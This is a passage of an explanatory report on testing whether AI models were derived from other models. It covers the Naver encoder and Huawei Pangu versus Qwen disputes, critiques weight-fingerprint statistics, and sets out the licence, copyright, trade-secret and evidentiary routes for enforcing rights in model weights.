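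Naver confirmed that it had used the outside encoder. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* quotes the company as calling this a "high-level engineering decision" and not a sign of technological dependence. Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which passes signals to the model, and argued that evaluators should distinguish the parts a team must develop independently from those that need no retraining. It also pointed to its own vision technology.

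This measurement would have been convincing even without the admission. A shared offset can inflate cosine similarity but not Pearson correlation, and the correlation was only slightly lower. Two independently trained encoders should have a correlation near zero, because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. Across a million unrelated weights, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.001. A correlation of 98.9% also means that Qwen's weights account for about 98% of the variation in Naver's (0.989² ≈ 0.978), so any further training changed the encoder very little.

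The result applies only to the encoder, so it would not have supported an accusation that Naver took its language model from Qwen or copied the whole model. Under the ministry's rules, though, using the encoder was enough to cause a problem. The programme was meant to protect South Korea from foreign companies raising prices or withdrawing licences, and Asia Business Daily noted that Naver's model might be hard to maintain if Alibaba withdrew permission to use the encoder.

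The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud at the programme's first evaluation later in January, saying the company's model did not meet the independence requirement. Upstage passed. In June, Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) presented HyperCLOVA X CLIP, a vision encoder the company built itself.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5-14B

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), publishing as the Honest AGI Community, accused Huawei in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each block has several MLPs, called experts, and uses only some of them for each word. Qwen 2.5-14B is an ordinary model with one MLP per block. They alleged that Huawei used upcycling, in which a developer copies an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and continues training. Huawei's documentation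 says that it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens.

Their fingerprint, called PDF in later work, ignores individual weights. For each model, the tester

1. takes the attention part's query, key, value and output matrices in every layer;
2. calculates the standard deviation of all the numbers in each matrix, which gives four sequences with one value per layer;
3. rescales each sequence to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1;
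4. calculates the Pearson correlation between the corresponding sequences of the two models, stretching the shorter sequence by interpolation if one model has fewer layers.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen 2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family had correlations between 0.4 and 0.9. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Pangu and Qwen were far more similar than independently developed models would be.

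They write that they assessed statistical significance with p-values, but they report none. Qwen 2.5-14B has 48 layers, and the usual formula gives a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ for a correlation of 0.927 between two sequences of 48 values. That formula assumes the values are independent, but neighbouring layers are not, because the spread of the weights tends to change gradually with depth. Any two sequences that rise together are highly correlated, even if nothing else about them matches.

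For example, suppose the spreads in six successive layers are 10, 12, 13, 15, 16 and 18 in one model and 20, 21, 24, 25, 28 and 29 in another. Their correlation is 0.97, entirely because both sets of spreads trend upward. The increases from layer to layer are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 in the first model and 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1 in the second. The correlation between these increases is −1, because one model's spread rises more whenever the other's rises less.

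Models can share such trends because they have similar architectures, initial settings and training recipes. Yoon and colleagues themselves write that the patterns reflect architecture as well as training history. In the SeedPrints experiment, two independent models trained on the same texts scored higher on this fingerprint than a true derivative.

In *Who Built This Model?* (August 2026), Chen, Shang and Liu ran a larger check on well-known models. They calculated the same fingerprint for 27 pairs of independent models, and five pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen 2.5-14B. The table lists these five and, for comparison, some pairs from the same developer.

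| Pair | Relationship | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5-14B | Disputed | 0.927 |
| Llama 2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Independent | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Independent | 0.952 |
| Yi-6B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Independent | 0.933 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | Independent | 0.931 |
| Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Independent | 0.928 |
| Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B | Same series, different sizes | 0.984 |
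| Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 2.5-14B | Same series, different sizes | 0.813 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B and its instruction-tuned version | Fine-tuned | 1.000 |

Ranking the disputed pair among the 27 independent ones gives a p-value of (1 + 5)/(27 + 1) ≈ 0.21. This is a rough estimate, since the 27 pairs come from only eight models, but it is far too high to be evidence of copying. The scores also depend heavily on the type of model. All 13 pairs that include Google's Gemma or the Falcon model scored between 0.48 and 0.78. Most of the other 14, whose designs are closer to Llama's, scored above 0.85.

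Yoon and colleagues found 0.927 so unusual partly because their collection, which was mostly Qwen and Llama models, did not include Mistral-7B or DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Each of the five high-scoring independent pairs includes at least one of those two models.

Some of Yoon and colleagues' other evidence favours the accusation. Pangu's score with Qwen 2.5-14B was higher than that of Qwen 2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba's own series. They also show that an acknowledged upcycled model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, kept the pattern of the ordinary model it came from, so upcycling could have left such a trace in Pangu. They found a close resemblance in the MLPs too, but support it with plotted curves and call the probability of a coincidence "extremely low" without calculating it.

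It is also unclear what a true derivative should score after so much further training. Chen and colleagues tested 20 ordinary fine-tuned models, and none scored below 0.997. A score of 0.927 is therefore too low for a light fine-tune, but it could be normal for a heavily retrained model, since none of the 20 had nearly 13 trillion tokens of extra training. Chen and colleagues propose a better-performing score based on the overall size of each weight matrix, but they did not test Pangu and give no p-value either.

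The shuffling test cannot supply the missing p-value, because reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change the standard deviation of its entries. Every shuffled copy of Qwen would get the same score as the original. Yoon and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it does prevent a copier from hiding the copying by reordering the weights. But it also means the tester can judge the score only by comparing it with other models' scores.

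Huawei's research lab, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation in July 2025, saying it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu among the 25 models on which they tried MDIR, their test on the embedding matrices. They name two Qwen models as upcycled but list Pangu separately, under models "of unclear origin", and do not name it as a derivative of Qwen.

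MDIR and the double matching of hidden units, which both work on models of different shapes, would be better ways to settle the dispute than the standard-deviation fingerprint. A small p-value from either, with a check on independent mixture-of-experts models, would be much stronger evidence than the fingerprint's correlation of 0.927. Huawei could also respond as Upstage did, by presenting checkpoints from early in Pangu's training.

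### Questions to put to an accusation

A reader who meets a new accusation of this kind can ask:

1. What do independent models score? The comparison should include models of similar design from several developers. Ranking a suspect among only 27 independent pairs can never give a p-value below about 0.04.
2. What does a known derivative score, after a similar amount of further training? An acknowledged fine-tune such as INTELLECT-3 is a good check on a suspected light fine-tune, but not on a model that may have had trillions of tokens of extra training.
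3. Does the score change when the tester shuffles the protected model's units or positions? If it does, the accuser can get a p-value without any reference models and should report it.
4. Which layers, components and statistics did the accuser try, and did they choose them before seeing the results? A figure for the best layer should come with the figures for all the others.
5. How much of the model does the match cover? If only the vision encoder matches, the accusation should be about the vision encoder.
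6. Can somebody else repeat the analysis? Sionic AI published the scripts for its revised version, so a sceptical reader can run them on other pairs of models.
7. Did the accuser ask for training records before going public? Upstage presented its checkpoints and logs within two days of the accusation, so waiting for them would have cost Ko very little.

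## Using a test result to enforce rights in a model

A lineage test can show that two models share a history. To win a claim, an owner also has to show that the suspect's maker did the copying, which takes dates, checkpoints or a record of the training order. The owner must also have a legal right in the weights, and the suspect's maker must have used them in a way that right forbids. For example, Miqu was derived from Llama 2, which Meta had published openly, and that descent did not by itself give Meta a claim.

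### Licence terms

The owner of an open-weight model will usually allege a breach of the model's licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allows people to modify and redistribute the model, but anyone who distributes a derivative must supply a copy of the licence, keep a copyright notice and display "Built with Llama" on a website or in the documentation. A developer who uses Llama or its outputs to create or improve a model, and then distributes that model, must also begin its name with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same terms.

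The clause about outputs covers distillation. A developer who trains a new network on Llama's answers has to put "Llama" in the new network's name, even though comparing the two networks' weights would show no link. If the developer left it out, Meta would need other evidence to prove the breach, such as a watermark in Llama's answers that the new network had learned to reproduce.

Upstage (2026) dated its Solar licence 16 January, two weeks after Kim Sung-hoon's public session in Seoul. The licence adopts the terms of Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, and adds a naming requirement. Anyone who distributes a model "created, trained, fine-tuned, or otherwise improved" using Solar must begin the model's name with "Solar" and display "Built with Solar" on its web pages or in its documentation. The licence does not mention outputs, so it is less clear whether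 the requirement applies to distillation.

The same test result can support different complaints, depending on the licence. In July 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) compared the licences of the four teams then in South Korea's national programme. Upstage kept its naming requirement for Solar Open 2, SK Telecom and LG used plain Apache 2.0, and Motif Technologies required written permission for any commercial use. A developer who sold an unlabelled derivative without permission would therefore breach Motif's licence by selling it and Upstage's by omitting the name. SK Telecom or LG could object only if the developer had left out the licence text or the required notices.

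Once an owner has proved descent, such breaches are easy to show, because anyone can read a model's name and web page. Enforcing the licence is harder. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that an open licence normally depends on copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement, and the licence grants that permission on conditions. If copyright does not protect weights, a copier needs no permission, and the licence can work only as a contract.

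A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets the weights from a third party's upload may never have agreed, although Meta's licence treats using the model as acceptance. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying that copyright law allows. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms. In 2023 Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of the first Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

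Even a successful contract claim may bring little in damages. Llama is free to license, so the loss from a missing "Built with Llama" label is hard to value. Termination is probably the more useful remedy. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaches it, and the licensee must then delete the model.

### Copyright in weights

US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office confirmed this in its January 2025 report on AI, which Finnegan's *AI Prompts Alone Are Not Human Authorship* (2025) summarises. An appeals court reached the same conclusion in Thaler v. Perlmutter, a case about a work that its applicant credited to a machine. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*.

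Neither of these concerned weights, but Henderson and Lemley think the reasoning applies to them. Developers choose the data and the training method, and an algorithm then sets billions of numbers that no person picked. Henderson and Lemley add that weights are largely functional, and that Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from copyright protection.

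The best counter-argument is an analogy with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copyright protects object code even though people cannot read it, and someone who copies weights takes the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

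An owner could instead base a copyright claim on the creative selection of the training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting most of the public web is creative enough. The argument is stronger for a small, hand-picked fine-tuning set. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) describes such sets as more likely to qualify as collective works, but leaves open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters makes a developer the author of the weights.

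Arguing that the weights contain protected training material could also backfire. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* explains that the Copyright Office, in its report on AI training, took the view that weights can be copies of the works a model learned from if they embody enough of those works' protected expression. Most of those works belong to other people, some of whom are suing AI developers on that theory.

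If courts recognised copyright in weights, a lineage test would be especially useful because independent creation is a complete defence to infringement, and the test's null hypothesis is close to that defence. The owner of a US work would have to apply for registration before suing, under Section 411(a) of the Copyright Act. If the Copyright Office refused, the owner could still sue and ask the court to decide.

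### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is a stronger basis for protecting weights that a company never released, because it does not require a human author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Published weights meet neither condition. The Act also states that independent derivation is not an improper way to acquire a secret, so here too an independence test is relevant to a defence that the defendant could raise.

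The owner has to prove that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain confidential information, including source code. The court dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding no allegation that the former employees had used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI, according to the order quoted in MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the amended complaint on 15 June and did not allow another, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The lawyer Sarah Tishler said of the case that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and "even downloaded files" are not enough by themselves, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*.

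The case was about code and know-how, whose influence on a finished model is hard to trace. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* warns that without deep access to the defendant's weights, training data and development history, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a capability. Copied weights are easier to trace, because a match between the two sets of weights is evidence that the defendant had the secret and used it.

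A US court normally lets a plaintiff demand the defendant's files only after the complaint has stated facts that make the claim plausible, and the best facts may be in those files. A test that only needs to query the suspect model could supply such facts without access to the files. For example, if the owner shuffled its training data and the suspect model's probabilities correlate with that order with a p-value of 10⁻⁸, the owner can cite that result in the complaint as a specific fact.

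### A Chinese ruling on copied parameters

As of December 2026, Douyin v. Yiruike appears to be the only court decision on copied weights. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect in June 2020 that turned users' faces into manga characters in real time. Seven weeks later, Yiruike launched a similar effect in its own app. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that Yiruike had copied its model's structure and parameters.

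On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, relying on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not copyright (National Law Review, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, 2025). The court found that Douyin's investment in the model had created a legally protected competitive interest, and that Yiruike had violated business ethics by using the model without permission.

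According to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court decided whether Yiruike had copied Douyin's model by considering whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to it, how the two models compared, and whether Yiruike could show independent development. The models were highly similar in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which process small patches of an image. Yiruike produced no adequate evidence to the contrary, so the court held it "highly probable" that Yiruike had used Douyin's model.

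Neither account mentions a p-value or a comparison with unrelated models. If the layers' values were nearly identical, the conclusion is probably right, because models initialised independently should not end up with the same values. Two companies' models could also match if both were fine-tuned from the same public model, but Yiruike could have shown this from its own records. China's Supreme People's Court included the case in its list of typical cases, which it publishes to make lower courts more consistent, so later Chinese plaintiffs will probably cite it. US law has no close equivalent to this broad protection.

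### What a court asks of the expert

US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court named several factors that a judge can consider, but a method can be admissible without satisfying all of them.

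| Factor | Exact weight test (shuffled hidden units) | Calibrated output test (agreement with reference models) | Raw similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes; it detected all 69 related pairs, and the p-values of 141 independent pairs spread evenly | Yes; a second group found 146 of 160 related pairs with it | Sometimes only after an accusation; five of 27 independent pairs then scored above Pangu and Qwen |
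| Known error rate | The tester chooses it, and a proof supports it if the owner's training met the conditions | One false positive in 2,400 pairs from different families, but also a false match between two Pythia models | None without comparison models |
| Standards for carrying it out | No official standard, but anyone can repeat it from a published seed and procedure | Each tester chooses the prompts and reference models | No agreed threshold |
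| Peer review | Published at a major machine-learning conference in 2025 | Papers and a rerun by other researchers | Ko posted the Solar figure on LinkedIn |
| General acceptance | Permutation tests are standard in statistics; using them on networks is new | The z-test is standard; there is no accepted way to choose reference models | Cosine similarity is a standard measure, but not accepted as proof of copying |

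An opponent will probably argue that the exact test doesn't apply to the case. The proof assumes that the owner's training treated all hidden units alike and that the owner did not rearrange the model afterwards. The expert should therefore bring the training code and evidence that the owner's model file existed before the suspect model did. An expert who used the matching test should report the exact p-value from random orders, because the approximate one is open to challenge.

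The calibrated output test is most vulnerable to challenge over its error rate, because nobody has measured well how often it wrongly links independent models trained on similar data. An expert who can test only through queries should report the test's results on the most similar independent models available.

A raw score, such as the cosine similarity of 0.989 between Solar and GLM, should be inadmissible on its own. It can become admissible if the expert compares it with the scores of shuffled copies or independent models, as Sionic AI did in its revised analysis.

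Which factors matter most may depend on the court. Meta's licences give exclusive jurisdiction to "the courts of California", and some judges have read such wording to mean only a state's own courts. For new scientific techniques, California's state courts ask mainly whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method, and every lineage test is weakest on that factor.

The other side will probably try to exclude whichever test the expert used. In a US suit over copied source code, the two sides filed a total of nine Daubert motions, according to Midpage's *Beijing Meishe Network Technology Co*.

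### From suspicion to claim

An owner who suspects copying can take the following steps.

1. **Preserve the suspect model.** Download the weights, configuration files, licence and description, and record the date and a cryptographic hash of each file. For an online service, save the questions, answers, dates and any version name. The developer may delete or replace the files, and a service can change the model behind it at any time. A saved answer proves only what the service returned that day.

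2. **Fix the test in writing.** The owner should publish or deposit the plan before comparing the models. This fails if the owner has already looked, in which case the owner should disclose the earlier comparisons and correct for them.

3. **Run the same test on independent models and on a known derivative.** Models with the right architecture may not exist, especially for an unusual design. An owner with enough money can train a small pair from different seeds, though small models are an imperfect substitute.

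4. **Ask the suspect's maker for an explanation.** Early checkpoints and training logs can help to end a mistaken dispute within days, as in the Upstage case that Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, describes. But a letter also warns a real copier, who can shuffle the hidden units of the next release or destroy records. The owner should finish the first step before writing, and ask the maker to preserve its checkpoints. US courts can penalise a party that destroys electronic evidence it had a duty to keep.

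5. **Have a neutral party repeat the analysis.** Neither company has to show its weights to the other if both give them to an expert bound to secrecy. The owner may also need to reveal part of the training order. Rule 706 allows a US federal judge to appoint such an expert. Before a lawsuit, the suspect's maker can simply decline to take part, and no established body exists to do this work.

6. **Seek the weights through disclosure.** With only query access, the owner can file a claim and ask the court to order production of the suspect's weights and checkpoints. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a party to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic records. The defendant will probably object that the request is too broad. A narrower request, for the MLP matrices of a few blocks and one early checkpoint, is enough for the matching tests and harder to refuse.

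The last step fails if the court dismisses the complaint first, as in xAI's case, or if the suspect's maker is in a country where the order has no force. The maker may also refuse to comply. OFweek reports that ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, refused to submit source code in a Chinese case in which the company Meishe accused it of copying software. A US judge can treat disputed facts as established against a party that disobeys a disclosure order. In Douyin's own case, the Beijing court similarly made Yiruike bear the consequences of its missing evidence.

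A developer's refusal to hand over its weights means much less outside court, where nobody has ordered it to do so and it may have good reasons to keep them from a competitor. The owner still has the same query results and has to decide whether they justify the cost of a lawsuit.

### The weight of a very small p-value

A judge or jury may read too much into a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸. It rules out coincidence, but the two models may still share a lawful common ancestor, or a licence may have allowed the use. Listeners may also mistake the p-value for the probability that the defendant is innocent, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The US Supreme Court discussed this fallacy in testimony about a DNA match in McDaniel v. Brown (2010).

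Prosecutors have also presented courts with tiny probabilities that were wrong. In People v. Collins (1968), California prosecutors multiplied guessed frequencies of traits such as a beard and a yellow car, and told the jury that the chance of another couple matching was one in 12 million. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because nobody had shown that the traits were independent. An expert who used Fisher's method to combine p-values from attention matrices would make the same error, because the method assumes that the p-values are independent.

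One reply is that a p-value of 0.0001, which an expert can get by using 9,999 shuffled copies, is almost as useful to the court as a far smaller one. Suppose that before the test the evidence makes copying 50% likely, independent development 49.5% likely, and a lawful common origin 0.5% likely, and that the test always detects shared weights. A positive result at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 then leaves a 1.00% chance that the defendant did not copy, compared with 0.99% at a threshold of 10⁻³⁰⁰. The possibility of a common origin accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt, and only other evidence can reduce it.

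Excluding the p-value would not protect the court, because the owner would still present some measure of similarity. A juror told that two models are 98.9% similar will probably be misled more than one given an exact p-value and the results for unrelated models. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence whose risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value, so the court could admit the test but bar the expert from quoting a number like 10⁻³⁰⁸.

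These replies work for an exact test on weights but are less convincing for an output test, where a lower threshold does not make a false match between similar models less likely. For example, the test that falsely linked two Pythia models would mislead a court just as much if the expert rounded its p-value up to 0.0001.
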